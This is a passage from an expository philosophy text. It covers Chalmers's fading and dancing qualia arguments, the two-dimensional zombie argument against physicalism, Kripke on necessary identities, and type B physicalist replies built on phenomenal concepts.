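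If experience vanished suddenly as chips replaced neurons, replacing a single neuron could remove a whole field of experience, and swapping the neuron and the chip back and forth would switch it on and off. No known fundamental law has jumps like that. So Chalmers considers Joe, who is halfway through the series of replacements. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache. But if his experience has faded, he may be seeing only a pale pink and feeling the mildest twinge. He would then be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the chips preserve Joe's experience.

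Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. John Searle suggested that, as the chips went in, you might instead realize with horror that you were going blind, and then hear your own voice calmly say that you see a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the brain could form the new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway and the chips are doing what the old neurons did. Joe cannot be secretly horrified unless beliefs can be independent of everything that happens in the brain.

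### Dancing qualia

The fading argument does not rule out a silicon copy with different experiences, such as one that sees blue where the original sees red. The intermediate systems would then see intermediate colours, and none would have to be badly mistaken about its experiences. Against this possibility, Chalmers argues that red and blue are too different to be linked by ten unnoticeable steps. Two systems somewhere in the series must therefore differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.

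Suppose you are one of these systems. Surgeons build a copy of the other system's silicon circuit and install it in your head as a backup, with a switch between it and your own neural circuit. When they flip the switch, your experience of the apple in front of you changes from red to blue, and when they flip it back, it changes to red again. But both circuits affect the rest of your brain in the same way, so you don't notice the change, you never say "something strange is going on", and your attention does not waver.

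Chalmers thinks this case is even less believable than Joe's, and the argument works against absent experience too. He warns that anyone who accepts the case as possible must worry about their own experience, because the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing the same job. If the material mattered, the colours we experience might be switching now without our noticing.

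He admits that the argument does not exclude a very slight shift, such as from dark red to a slightly darker red, or a change in a part of the visual field that the subject is not attending to. But he thinks it unlikely that nature would allow only such small differences.

### What a dualist can accept

Chalmers calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism. Functional organization is enough for experience under our laws of nature, but experience need not consist of it. Even if fading and dancing qualia were contradictory, the arguments could not show that zombies are metaphysically impossible. They would show only that if one system with a given organization is conscious, so is every other system with that organization. This conditional still holds in a zombie world, because no system with that organization is conscious there. The arguments also assume that you or I have experiences,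 and we do not know a priori that this follows from our physical make-up.

Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is compatible with worlds with different laws, where two functional duplicates differ in experience because they are made of different materials. The principle also does not guarantee that silicon could have the required organization, since the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have it. A property dualist can therefore say that a silicon copy of the cook, if anyone could build one, would feel the burn, and that the cook's physical duplicate in a zombie world would not.

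The main objection is that the arguments trust introspection too much. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if the new circuit sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the old one, it is not absurd to suppose that introspection would miss a real change in experience. Chalmers claims that this is very implausible, though not that it is contradictory, because rational people can normally tell when their experiences change greatly. But all our evidence for that comes from people with ordinary neurons. A person with a switch in their head would report no change whether or not there was one, so the report, which Chalmers says would be hard to dispute, cannot count as evidence that the colour stayed the same.

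His better argument is that there is no other principled place to draw the line. If replacing a neuron with a chip can alter experience, it is hard to say why replacing some of the neuron's molecules cannot. A dualist who thinks that experience depends on living cells needs a law that specifies which changes of material matter. That law would be more complicated than one based only on organization, but it is possible, and Joe may be wrong about his headache.

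## The two-dimensional argument from conceivability to possibility

The second line of the zombie argument is that whatever is conceivable is possible, and water, like heat, seems to be a counterexample. "Water is not H2O" is conceivable, because nobody could rule it out a priori, but if Kripke is right, it is impossible. A physicalist can say that zombies are also conceivable but impossible. In reply, Chalmers argues that people who conceive of water without H2O are conceiving of something possible, and that most physicalists cannot accept the corresponding possibility for zombies.

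### Kripke on heat and pain

Kripke thinks such identities are necessary because of how certain words refer. A rigid designator is a term that picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone other than Franklin could have invented them. If both terms in a true identity are rigid, they never pick out different things, so the identity is necessary. Kripke treats "heat", "molecular motion", "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" as rigid, so on his view, if pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could have occurred without the other.

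An identity theorist therefore has to explain why it seems that they could. Kripke's explanation for heat is that people identify it by a sensation, and something else could have caused that sensation in a situation that seemed exactly like ours. They mistake this possibility for the possibility that heat is something else.

The explanation does not carry over to pain, because people pick out pain by how it feels. Whatever feels like pain is pain, so when people seem to conceive of C-fibre stimulation without pain, they cannot be mistaking it for some other possibility that is consistent with pain being C-fibre stimulation.

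Some identity theorists reply that a brain state counts as a pain because of its causal role, and that it might not have had that role, just as Franklin might not have invented anything. Kripke considers this absurd because it implies that the very pain someone feels now could have existed without being a mental state.

Soames (2015), in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, disputes both points. He denies that people pick out heat through a sensation. To show what "heat" refers to, someone moves close to the stove and says "that". Feeling heat is perceiving it, just as seeing a dog is perceiving the dog, and nobody defines their dog as the cause of a visual experience. In his view, heat without molecular motion seems possible mainly because we cannot rule it out a priori, and an identity theorist can say the same about C-fibre stimulation without pain.

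Soames also sketches a functionalist view on which pain is an inner perception of injury that plays a certain role. If evolution had gone differently, other fibres might have played that role, so a C-fibre stimulation that is now a pain might have existed without being a pain. But he has doubts about this view, because he is not confident that creatures would feel pain if they detected injuries through pleasant musical sounds and reacted to them much as we react to pain. He concludes only that Kripke's arguments are inconclusive.

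### Two ways to evaluate "water is H2O"

Chalmers keeps the idea that something possible lies behind these cases, but he states it differently. Suppose that in some world the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and oceans is XYZ, a compound other than H2O, as on Hilary Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth. Whether "water is H2O" is true of that world depends on how one considers that world.

To consider the world as actual is to suppose that our own world is like that. If chemists discovered that our lakes had always contained XYZ, we should conclude that water is XYZ. To consider the world as counterfactual is to accept that our lakes contain H2O and ask how things would have been if they had contained XYZ instead. If Kripke is right, they would have contained something that looked like water but wasn't.

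The primary intension of a sentence is a function that gives its truth value at each world considered as actual. The secondary intension gives its truth value at each world considered as counterfactual. Since our lakes do contain H2O, "water is H2O" has these values:

| Reading of "water is H2O" | World with H2O in the lakes | World with XYZ in the lakes |
|---|---|---|
| Primary (world considered as actual) | True | False |
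| Secondary (world considered as counterfactual) | True | True |

The values in the bottom row depend on what our own lakes contain. If our lakes had turned out to contain XYZ, both values would be "false". The semantics is two-dimensional because a truth value can depend both on which world is actual and on which world we are asking about. The values in the top row do not depend on what our lakes contain, so according to Chalmers a person can work them out a priori.

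A sentence is primarily possible if its primary intension is true at some world, and secondarily possible if its secondary intension is. "Water is not H2O" is primarily but not secondarily possible. Someone who conceives of it is conceiving of a possible world with XYZ in the lakes, but should not describe that world as one where water is not H2O.

Strictly speaking, primary intensions apply to centred worlds, which are worlds with one individual and one time marked as the centre. Without a centre, it would be unclear whom "I" refers to, or when "now" is.

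Chalmers thinks his version avoids a flaw in Kripke's. Suppose someone looking at a clear sky introduces "Bill" as a rigid name for whatever colour quality is at the centre of their visual field. Bill is in fact the experienced quality of blueness, but it seems that Bill could have turned out to be another quality. Kripke would explain this by describing a person whose situation seems exactly the same but for whom the sentence "Bill is blueness" is false. No such person is possible, because anyone whose situation seems the same also experiences blueness. An identity theorist could then say that pain is related to C-fibre stimulation as Bill is to blueness. Chalmers's version doesn't require the situations to seem the same. Someone who supposes that the quality at the centre of their visual field is actually redness should conclude that Bill is redness, so "Bill is not blueness" is primarily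 possible.

### The argument in five lines

This distinction protects the link between conceivability and possibility, but it also weakens the conclusion. If P without Q is conceivable, it follows only that P without Q is primarily possible. Physicalists deny that it is secondarily possible, which is to deny that P could have been true without Q. Chalmers therefore adds a line:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
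2. If this is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, then it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
4. If it is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
5. Therefore physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Lines 1 and 4 are familiar from the simpler version. For line 1, it is enough to conceive that the cook is a zombie. This line may seem harder to accept now, because a centred world has someone at its centre and it is hard to imagine being a zombie oneself, but the centre can be a conscious person wondering about the cook.

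Line 2 follows from the general principle that whatever is ideally conceivable is primarily possible. Chalmers supports the principle by arguing that the usual counterexamples are not counterexamples to it. Goldbach's conjecture and its denial are probably not both ideally conceivable, and "water is not H2O" is primarily possible. Kripke's other examples are like the water example. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, so Hesperus could not have been anything but Phosphorus. But if we discovered that the bright objects in the evening and morning skies were different bodies, we would say that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. A type B physicalist who rejects line 2 must accept what Chalmers calls a strong necessity, an a posteriori truth that holds at every world on both readings.

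Line 3 needs the most justification. Suppose that P is true and Q is false at some world considered as actual. If P's primary and secondary intensions are the same, and so are Q's, then P is also true and Q false at that world considered as counterfactual, so P without Q is secondarily possible.

### Why the intensions of Q coincide

The two intensions of "water" differ because a liquid such as XYZ can look and behave like water without being water. If Kripke is right about pain, a state is pain if and only if it feels like pain, whichever world is actual. So if "the cook's hand hurts" is false at a world considered as actual, it is also false at that world considered as counterfactual.

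Chalmers (2004), in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, discusses an apparent exception from the philosopher John Perry. Someone who has forgotten what cinnamon and nutmeg smell like can conceive that the two smells are the same, although they are different and so could not have been the same. Chalmers replies that this person now thinks of each smell as the one that cinnamon or nutmeg once had for them, rather than in terms of what it is like. A description such as "the smell that cinnamon once had for me" picks out different smells in different worlds.

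But the argument doesn't depend on Q having a single intension. Suppose "pain" refers to a brain state, but people pick out this state by another property, as they pick out water by its look and behaviour. Then there could still be a world with our physics in which nothing had that property. Chalmers points out that pain itself might then be physical while the property by which we recognize it was not. This is close to the objection about painfulness that troubled Smart.

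### Why the intensions of P may differ

Physicists characterize mass by what it does, such as making bodies resist acceleration and attract one another. Suppose a property M does this in our world, and a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", does it in another world. If our world turned out to be like that other world, we should say schmass is mass. But if we consider the other world as counterfactual, then on the view Chalmers finds most plausible it contains no mass, just as lakes of XYZ contain no water. So P can be true at a world considered as actual if that world has the same physical structure as ours, even if different intrinsic properties fill that structure.

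A physicalist could use this to resist the argument by saying that someone who conceives of the cook's zombie twin may be conceiving of a being made of schmass, and that any being with the same structure and real mass would feel the burn. If so, P without Q is primarily but not secondarily possible. But on this view pain depends on the intrinsic nature of mass and similar properties as well as on structure. This is Russellian monism, which is why it appears in lines 3 and 5.

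Some philosophers instead hold that mass is necessarily whatever plays the role of mass. On this view, the two intensions of P coincide, so its proponents cannot avoid the argument's conclusion in this way.

Even if these intrinsic properties count as physical, Chalmers thinks many physicalists will reject Russellian monism because it has so much in common with property dualism. Grover Maxwell found the same gap in Kripke's argument in 1978. Kripke had asked whether pain could differ from how it appears, but not whether C-fibre stimulation could. If C-fibre stimulation has a hidden intrinsic nature, that nature might be pain, in which case the identity theory would be true.

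The framework doesn't support every dualist argument. Descartes thought he could conceive of existing without his body, and concluded that he was not his body. Chalmers grants that "I am not my body" is conceivable and therefore primarily possible. But Descartes's conclusion requires secondary possibility, which doesn't follow because the primary and secondary intensions of "I" differ. "I" picks out whoever is at the centre of a world considered as actual, but it picks out the actual speaker in a world considered as counterfactual. Chalmers sees no straightforward way to repair the argument.

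### "I", "now" and "this experience"

Perry and Jenann Ismael suggest that words for experiences may work like "I" and "now". Someone could know every objective truth about the universe without knowing that it is 8 p.m. They could then conceive that all those truths hold and that it is not 8 p.m. now. But nobody concludes from this that the present time is an extra, non-physical part of the universe. "It is not 8 p.m. now" is true at some centred world, but that world can be our own, centred on another hour. If Q works like this, a centred world where P is true and Q is false might also be our own world, centred elsewhere. That would not threaten physicalism, and line 3 would be false.

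Chalmers responds by adding to P the "that's all" clause and the missing information about who the person at the centre is and what time it is. Someone who knows this can no longer conceive that it is some other time, but can still conceive that the cook is a zombie. Mary would still not know what red looks like.

An opponent could add another term of this kind, "this experience", and say that the missing information includes the truth that this experience is a certain brain state. If P includes the fact that someone is in that brain state, it would then follow that someone has this experience, and the zombie hypothesis would be contradictory.

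In reply, Chalmers compares Mary to Jack. Jill tells Jack she will show him her favourite shape, and shows him a circle. Jack can think "her favourite shape is this one", but he can also think "this one is a circle", which is further information. Similarly, when Mary sees a tomato she can think "this experience is like that", where "that" stands for her new concept of what seeing red is like. If her concept just meant "this experience", the thought would be trivial. Before her release, someone could give Mary a map of her own brain with arrows marked "this is here", and she still would not know what red looks like.

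In response, Perry accepted that Mary has two concepts and called the second one "the experience of seeing wow". He said she learns that this experience is the experience of seeing red. Chalmers agreed, but said she also learns that seeing red is the wow experience, and that the knowledge argument depends on this second piece of knowledge. Chalmers seems right, because the knowledge Perry describes only connects her present experience with a name she already had.

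Chalmers admits that this rules out only those physicalist accounts of phenomenal concepts that model them on words like "I" and "this". In his last reply, Perry argued that an identity theorist can reject the step from primary to secondary possibility, because the two intensions of P might differ. Chalmers answered that this leads to Russellian monism, a view Perry had shown no sympathy for.

### Is the semantics sound?

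Some philosophers reject two-dimensional semantics itself. Chalmers notes that George Bealer, in a 2002 paper, and Soames, in a book on the subject, mainly attack claims about meaning, such as the claim that primary intensions help explain what belief reports ascribe to people. The zombie argument requires only that sentences have truth values at worlds considered as actual, whether or not these values are part of what the sentences mean.

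Soames's later point about heat is more relevant. He applies it to his dog Lilly, who could not have existed without being an animal. When he conceives of Lilly as not being an animal, he says, he is thinking of Lilly herself and conceiving of something impossible, not thinking of a robot copy that looks like her. Chalmers can accept this account of what Soames has in mind. He needs only a possible world where a robot has played Lilly's part all along, so that someone who found their own world to be like that should conclude that Lilly is not an animal. Soames gives no reason to doubt that there is such a world. But he holds that some conceivable states of the universe are states it could not have been in, and on his account nothing guarantees that each of these has a possible counterpart. So zombies might be conceivable without being even primarily possible.

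A dualist can also make the argument without most of the two-dimensional framework. Chalmers calls a term semantically neutral if what it picks out at counterfactual worlds does not depend on which world is actual. "Water" is not neutral, but "pain" plausibly is. The dualist then needs only the principle that a conceivable situation is possible if it can be described in neutral terms. Consider a situation, described in such terms, that has the structure of our physics but in which nobody feels pain. If this is conceivable, the principle implies that it is possible, and again either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

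Bealer himself uses a similar principle against the identity theory. He argues that a being with fewer parts than any C-fibre could have been in pain, and concludes that pain is not the firing of C-fibres. So philosophers who reject two-dimensional semantics still have to decide whether conceivability is a guide to possibility.

### Howell's reductio

Howell (2008), in *The Two-Dimensionalist Reductio*, tries to turn that link against itself. He asks us to consider the statement SN, that there are fewer possible worlds than conceivable ones. In outline, his argument is:

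1. SN is conceivable.
2. If whatever is conceivable is primarily possible, then SN is primarily possible.
3. The primary and secondary intensions of SN coincide, so SN is also secondarily possible.
4. SN concerns the whole range of possible worlds, so if it is true at any of them it is true at all of them.
5. So SN is true, and some conceivable things are not possible.

Line 3 relies on the idea that if SN is true, it is a necessary truth that we could know a priori, so its truth doesn't depend on which world is actual. The principle Chalmers uses to support his second premise therefore seems to imply that it is itself false.

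Chalmers has answered a similar argument from Stephen Yablo about a god who exists necessarily. To conceive of such a god, a person has to conceive that it exists in every possible world even though a godless world is conceivable, which means conceiving that the principle is false. Chalmers thinks the principle is true a priori, though not obviously. Its denial may then be prima facie conceivable, like the denial of a difficult theorem, but it is not ideally conceivable. The same answer would apply to SN.

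Howell expected this answer and raised several objections. He suspects that "ideally conceivable" just means "conceivable in whatever way guarantees possibility". This seems unfair, since Chalmers defines the term by what perfect a priori reasoning could rule out. A stronger objection is that SN seems as free of contradiction as a zombie, so if we cannot trust our judgement that SN is coherent, we should have the same doubt about zombies. Howell adds that Chalmers has not derived a contradiction from SN. At most, he thinks, Chalmers has shown that SN makes for an "unlovely" theory of possibility, and many people find epiphenomenalism unlovely too.

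Chalmers considers a simpler reply defensible but does not prefer it. This reply restricts the principle to statements about what a world contains, excluding those about what is possible or necessary. The principle would then cover P and Q but not SN. This blocks the reductio, but a physicalist can still ask why the restricted principle should be true.

### From scenarios to worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The 2D Argument Against Materialism* divides that principle into two claims. The first is that if P without Q is ideally conceivable, then P is true and Q is false in some scenario, where a scenario is a complete and coherent way the world might be for all anyone can know a priori. This is nearly true by definition. The second claim, which is the substantive one, is that every scenario corresponds to a metaphysically possible world.

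Wu (2023) defends the argument in *An Analysis and Defence of the Two-Dimensional Zombie Argument*. Mendonça and Telles de Menezes (2023), in *A Scrutiny of the Two-Dimensional Argument Against Physicalism*, consider it "at best inconclusive" because they think the substantive claim has no non-circular support. In the case of water, we can describe a world with XYZ in the lakes and have independent reason to think it possible, but the only description we have of a zombie world is the zombie hypothesis itself. They object that Chalmers rejects apparent counterexamples partly because the link between scenarios and worlds holds so well elsewhere, even though the dispute is about whether it holds everywhere.

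The charge of circularity is too strong, because someone who generalizes from water, heat and Hesperus to a new case is reasoning inductively. But Mendonça and Telles de Menezes are right that the new case differs from the familiar ones, where both sides already accept that the relevant world is possible.

Polcyn (2011), in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism and Its Semantic Premise*, explains why identities such as "water is H2O" are a posteriori. We pick out water by its look and behaviour, which other substances could have shared, so we needed experiments to discover that it is H2O. According to the physicalists Polcyn discusses, Chalmers tacitly assumes that every a posteriori necessity works this way. If pain is a brain state and we refer to both directly, the identity would be an exception. Polcyn concedes that there is arguably no other identity of this kind, so physicalists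 have to explain why nobody could discover this one a priori.

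## The reply that zombies are conceivable but impossible

Type B physicalists accept that a priori reasoning cannot rule out zombies, but they hold that zombies are impossible. David Papineau's *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* describes the view as a concession to Jackson and Kripke. Earlier physicalists thought that every concept of pain was the concept of a state with a certain causal role, so they called zombies inconceivable. Type B physicalists accept that people can also think of pain in terms of how it feels, but claim that the state they are thinking of is still physical or functional.

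Most physicalists who give this reply say that pain is identical with some brain state, and that scientists have to discover which one. Finding a brain state that always accompanies pain would not be enough to show that the two are identical, since dualists expect the same correlation. Physicalists therefore add an argument about causes. The cook's pain seems to cause the cry, and if causal closure holds, the cook's neurons are enough to cause it too. The simplest way for both to be true is for the pain to be activity in those neurons. If it is, a zombie twin is impossible, because it would be in the state that is pain without being in pain.

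### Identities without explanations

A dualist will ask why that brain state hurts. According to Chalmers, Papineau answers that identities do not need explaining. "Cicero" and "Tully", for example, are two names for one Roman orator. A historian can explain why he had two names, or why a student took him for two people, but there is nothing further to explain about why Cicero is Tully. Likewise, if pain is a brain state, there is nothing to explain about why the state comes with pain, because they are the same thing.

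Chalmers replies, as he does to Smart's complaint about simplicity, that people can at least deduce other identities from the complete physical truth. Type B physicalists have to treat the identity of pain with a brain state as primitive, because type A physicalism would be true if anyone could deduce it. Their explanation of the cook's pain therefore needs a bridging principle, just as a dualist's does. Chalmers thinks this keeps the letter of materialism but gives up much of its spirit.

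Papineau still has to say why "pain is a brain state" seems to call for an explanation when "Cicero is Tully" does not. In his view, everyone has an intuition, prior to any philosophy, that mind and brain are distinct, and this intuition gives the arguments for dualism a "spurious plausibility". People who cannot quite believe the identity keep asking how the brain produces the pain. That may well be why the question persists, but it doesn't support the identity, which has to rest chiefly on the argument about causes.

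### Can anyone deduce that water is H2O?

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker (1999) deny that pain is exceptional. They argue that nobody could deduce even an ordinary truth, such as that water boils at 100 degrees, from microphysics. One of their reasons is that a word like "water" usually has no explicit definition, in microphysical or other terms, from which a deduction could start. If they are right, being unable to deduce truths about pain from microphysics doesn't show that pain is non-physical, since nobody draws that conclusion about water. Papineau agrees that requiring materialists to deduce everything a priori asks too much, even outside the philosophy of mind.

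Chalmers and Jackson (2001) answered that a deduction doesn't need a definition. Few people could define "water", but people given a full description of the liquid in the lakes, including what it is made of and how it looks and behaves, could tell that it is H2O, or XYZ if the description were different. Chalmers and Jackson also allow the reasoner more than P. They add a "that's all" clause, information about where and when the reasoner is, and the truths about experience, which matter because people pick out water partly by how it looks and tastes. If P alone is not enough to deduce that water boils at 100 degrees, the missing information may just be facts about experience, in which case water is not an independent example of the same gap.

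Block and Stalnaker also discuss "ghost water", a non-physical substance that exists alongside H2O and has all the same effects. Balog (2012, *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*) points out that even if ghost water existed, "water" would refer to both it and H2O. We still could not make sense of the idea that water merely accompanies H2O, whereas we can make sense of the idea that pain merely accompanies a brain state, and some dualists believe it. Levine similarly argues that people can conceive, in a "thick" sense, of zombies but not of "zombie-water", a microphysical duplicate of water that is not water.

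Balog, a physicalist, is conceding this point to Chalmers. Even if Block and Stalnaker are right about deduction, type B physicalists still have to explain why pain seems so different from water. In *Type-Q Materialism*, Mandik and Weisberg avoid this task by following W. V. Quine, who rejected any sharp line between a priori and empirical truths. They suggest that a future theory of the brain may change our concept of experience enough to make the deduction possible.

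### Necessities stronger than Kripke's

The two-dimensional argument makes the difference between pain and water more precise. "Water is H2O" is necessary, but it is false at the world with XYZ in its lakes if we consider that world as actual. Suppose "if P, then Q" were necessary in the same way. P would then be true and Q false at some possible world considered as actual, and the argument would lead from there to dualism or Russellian monism. To avoid both, a type B physicalist has to say that there is no such world. "If P, then Q" would then be what Chalmers calls a strong necessity, true at every possible world, whether considered as actual or as counterfactual, although nobody can know it a priori. People who conceive of zombies would have no possible world in mind, whereas people who conceive of water without H2O have one in mind and misdescribe it.

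Chalmers thinks there are no strong necessities. One proposed counterexample comes from theists who hold that an omniscient being exists in every possible world, though nobody can prove this a priori. If they are right, the being's existence is a strong necessity, because what counts as an omniscient being, unlike what counts as water, does not depend on which world is actual. Chalmers replies that if nobody can know a priori that the being exists, it exists at best contingently. An opponent can object that this assumes what he is trying to prove.

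His better answer is that the example would not help physicalists. If God exists in every possible world, then God exists in every world where P is true, so the physical facts necessitate God's existence. But nobody would conclude that God is physical. Likewise, a strong necessity could link brain states to pain even if the two were quite different things.

The second example is the view that the laws of nature could not have been different. On a moderate version, which Sydney Shoemaker defends, mass could not have obeyed other laws, but there may be worlds where a different property, schmass, does. If we discovered that our world was like that, we would say that mass obeys those other laws, so on this version the actual laws are not strong necessities. They would be strong necessities only if no possible world contained any fundamental properties or laws except ours. Chalmers sees no good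 reason to believe this, because the arguments about mass support only the moderate version. Even if it were true, a law would still connect distinct properties, so dualists could still say that pain is something over and above the brain, though they would have to stop saying that zombies are possible.

Chalmers finds mathematics more troubling. The Continuum Hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. If it is true but even a perfect reasoner could not find this out, it is a strong necessity. Chalmers doubts both that the hypothesis is definitely true or false and that a perfect reasoner would be unable to settle it. He adds that people only fail to rule out such claims or their denials, whereas they can positively imagine a zombie. A dualist who relies on positive conceivability can therefore accept that mathematics contains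 unknowable truths.

His own first objection to strong necessities is that they are brute. When scientists find a fundamental principle that nobody can know a priori, it is a law of nature, and he takes such laws to be contingent. He also thinks the only motive for believing in a strong necessity about experience is to save materialism.

Chalmers then argues that everyone needs a range of possible worlds wide enough to include whatever is ideally conceivable. Even if every world with laws unlike ours were metaphysically impossible, a physicist looking for the true laws would still reason about what would happen if they were different, and philosophers would need worlds with those different laws to make sense of her reasoning. Type B physicalists can likewise follow a science fiction story about zombies and work out what is true in it. This range of worlds is enough to account for Kripke's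 examples, provided we consider each world both as actual and as counterfactual. Anyone who believes in strong necessities adds a second, narrower range of worlds that are "really" possible. Chalmers argues that this second range explains nothing more and makes it mysterious how we know what is possible. He asks why, if possibility has nothing to do with conceivability, there shouldn't be just one possible world, or 37.

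A physicalist can answer that the narrower range is useful because physicalism is a claim about what the physical facts necessitate. The argument about causes supports that claim without relying on what anyone can conceive. Chalmers grants that independent reasons for materialism give it some support, but he wants physicalists to explain where this extra kind of necessity comes from. Those who believe in it only for consciousness also have to explain why consciousness is an exception.

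### Max Black's objection

An older objection reaches a similar result without possible worlds. It is the objection about painfulness that Smart attributed to the philosopher Max Black and found hardest to answer. Someone who does not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus thinks of Venus by way of two different properties, being a bright object in the evening sky and being a bright object in the morning sky. If pain is a brain state, and people could be surprised to learn this, then they must also think of that state by way of two properties. One is neural, and the other is how the state feels, which according to the objection is not physical. The identity theory might then be true of pain while property dualism was true of its painfulness.

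Saying that painfulness is just another neural property does not help, because that claim would also surprise people and so raise the same question about painfulness. Smart answered that reports of pain leave open what sort of thing pain is. Type B physicalists can hardly say this, because they accept that thinking of pain by its feel is different from thinking of it by its causes.

Block and Michael Tye suggested a case in which neither of two ways of thinking about a substance relies on its accidental properties. A quantum-mechanical description and the formula "H2O" may both pick out the same substance by what it essentially is, yet nobody can tell a priori that they match. Chalmers replies that one substance can have several essential properties, so the case still involves two properties. Both are physical, so the example shows that a second property need not be non-physical. But it doesn't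 stop the regress about painfulness. To stop it, physicalists need a way of thinking about pain that involves no further property at all, and several believe phenomenal concepts provide one.

### Why zombies might seem possible in a physical world

Carruthers and Veillet (2007), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, describe how physicalists have used phenomenal concepts, which present an experience in terms of what it is like, to answer the arguments about zombies, inverts and the explanatory gap. These physicalists argue that the gap lies between two sorts of concept, and that people would find zombies conceivable even if everything were physical. They have given several accounts of what makes phenomenal concepts special.

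Brian Loar (1990) compared phenomenal concepts to the concept a walker has of a certain cactus. She can recognize the plant as "one of those" without knowing any botany. A botanist has a theoretical concept of the same species, and neither of them could work out by reflection alone that they are thinking of the same plant. Loar held that "this feeling" is also a recognitional concept, and that it can refer to a brain state that neuroscientists describe in theoretical terms. Since the two concepts have no a priori connection, people can coherently suppose that the brain state occurs without the feeling.

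The walker recognizes the cactus by some other property, such as the visual experience it causes, but according to Loar, people recognize pain by nothing except the pain itself. This would answer Max Black, because the dualist would have no second property to call non-physical.

Chalmers thinks this difference undermines the comparison. The walker and the botanist can have the same plant in mind because the walker picks it out indirectly, by its look. Without that indirect route, the cactus case gives no reason to think a recognitional concept and a theoretical one would refer to the same thing. In other cases, he says, if two concepts are independent and each picks out its object directly, they pick out different objects. If Loar insisted that we can experience a physical property as a feeling, with no other property in between, he would be assuming the necessary connection he set out to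 explain.

Papineau compared phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. We can refer to a word by displaying it between quotation marks, and he suggested that we refer to an experience by filling the gap in "the experience: ..." with the experience itself, or with an imaginative re-creation of it. A neuroscientist's concept of the same state contains no such sample. Papineau later revised this account because Mary, after leaving her room, might think, "I am not now having that experience, nor imagining it." This thought could surely be true, but on the quotational account she would have to have or imagine the experience to think it, which would make the thought false.

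To avoid the problem, Papineau modelled phenomenal concepts on perceptual ones. Someone who sees a bird at the bottom of the garden stores a sensory template of it. When the bird returns, the template becomes active again, and the person can add information about the bird to it. The template refers to the same bird every time, unlike the word "that", whose reference changes from one occasion to the next. On the revised account, Mary can use her concept when she isn't having the experience. He thinks his replies to Jackson and Kripke survive the change.

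Balog holds that when people think about a pain they are having, the pain is part of the thought, which is what makes it a thought about pain. With most concepts, the physical make-up of a thought doesn't determine what it is about. Any neural pattern could serve for a thought about water if it stood in the right causal relation to water. Thoughts about other people's pains, or about one's own past pains, do not contain pain, but they depend on thoughts that do.

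Balog uses this to explain why people can conceive of zombies and why there is an explanatory gap. Zombies are conceivable because no description fixes what "pain" refers to, so no description of the brain can contradict the supposition that pain is absent. The gap arises because having the pain gives us a real grasp of what it is like, and this grasp does not come from information about causes. More information about what neurons do will therefore never seem to explain the feeling. Chemistry can explain water because nearly everything we know about water concerns what it does and what it is made of.

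Christopher Hill, later with Brian McLaughlin, appealed to differences in cognitive role. People imagine experiences with one faculty and think about brains with another, and the two work independently. Anyone can therefore combine the thought of a complete working brain with the thought that nothing is felt. According to Hill and McLaughlin, a sensation and its brain state would seem only contingently connected even if they were identical.

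Chalmers objects that people also use different processes to think about colour and shape. Psychologists could use this to explain why we can conceive of red squares, but nobody would infer that red squares are impossible. A physicalist might reply that we have seen red squares and have never seen a zombie. But Chalmers also mentions five-horned animals and silicon-based life, which most people consider possible without having seen any. Hill and McLaughlin explain why zombies are conceivable, but not why, in this case, something conceivable should be impossible.

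### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no theory of this kind can succeed, whatever its details. Let C be the claim that people have concepts with the special feature that the physicalist proposes. To support physicalism, C has to explain our epistemic situation, and physics has to explain C. By our epistemic situation, Chalmers means which of our beliefs about experience are true, which are justified, and which amount to substantial knowledge. His argument is:

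1. If P without C is conceivable, physics cannot explain C.
2. If P without C is not conceivable, C cannot explain our epistemic situation.
3. Therefore either physics cannot explain C, or C cannot explain our epistemic situation.

Line 1 repeats the reasoning behind the original gap. If someone can conceive of our physics without these concepts, the physical facts do not make clear why we have the concepts, just as they do not make clear why we have experiences. Type B physicalists usually accept this link between conceivability and explanation, although they reject the one between conceivability and possibility.

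For line 2, suppose that C follows from the physical facts. Any zombie we conceive of must then have the special concepts too. When Mary's zombie twin leaves the black-and-white room, she gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now". But she does not learn what seeing red is like, because she has no conscious experience. Mary and her twin have the same special concepts, but only Mary gains substantial knowledge, so the concepts cannot explain that knowledge. The argument requires only that zombies are conceivable, which Chalmers's opponents grant, and not that they are possible.

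Chalmers applies the dilemma to Papineau's quotational concepts by imagining an engineer who builds a system that refers to one of its internal states by embedding that state in a larger representation. The system might register "I am in this state now". But if the engineer replaced the embedded state with a different one that did the same job, we would not expect the system to know anything different. Chalmers calls this a thin account, because physics can explain such a system but the system would not have Mary's knowledge. If we assume instead that the embedded state is an experience, replacing it with another experience would change what the system knew, but the account would be thick, meaning it took for granted what physics was supposed to explain. He considers Loar's account thick and Papineau's own version thin, along with Hill's if it concerns only functional roles.

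### Can a physicalist accept the dilemma?

A physicalist can resist line 2 by saying that zombies would know as much as we do. Chalmers finds this idea in Papineau's discussion of a silicon zombie. Mary's zombie twin would not learn about experience, but she would learn just as much about another of her states, which Chalmers calls "schmenomenal". Some general theories of the mind may seem to support this reply. If a belief is about whatever reliably causes it, and reliably produced true beliefs are knowledge, then a zombie's beliefs about its inner states may count as knowledge just as ours do.

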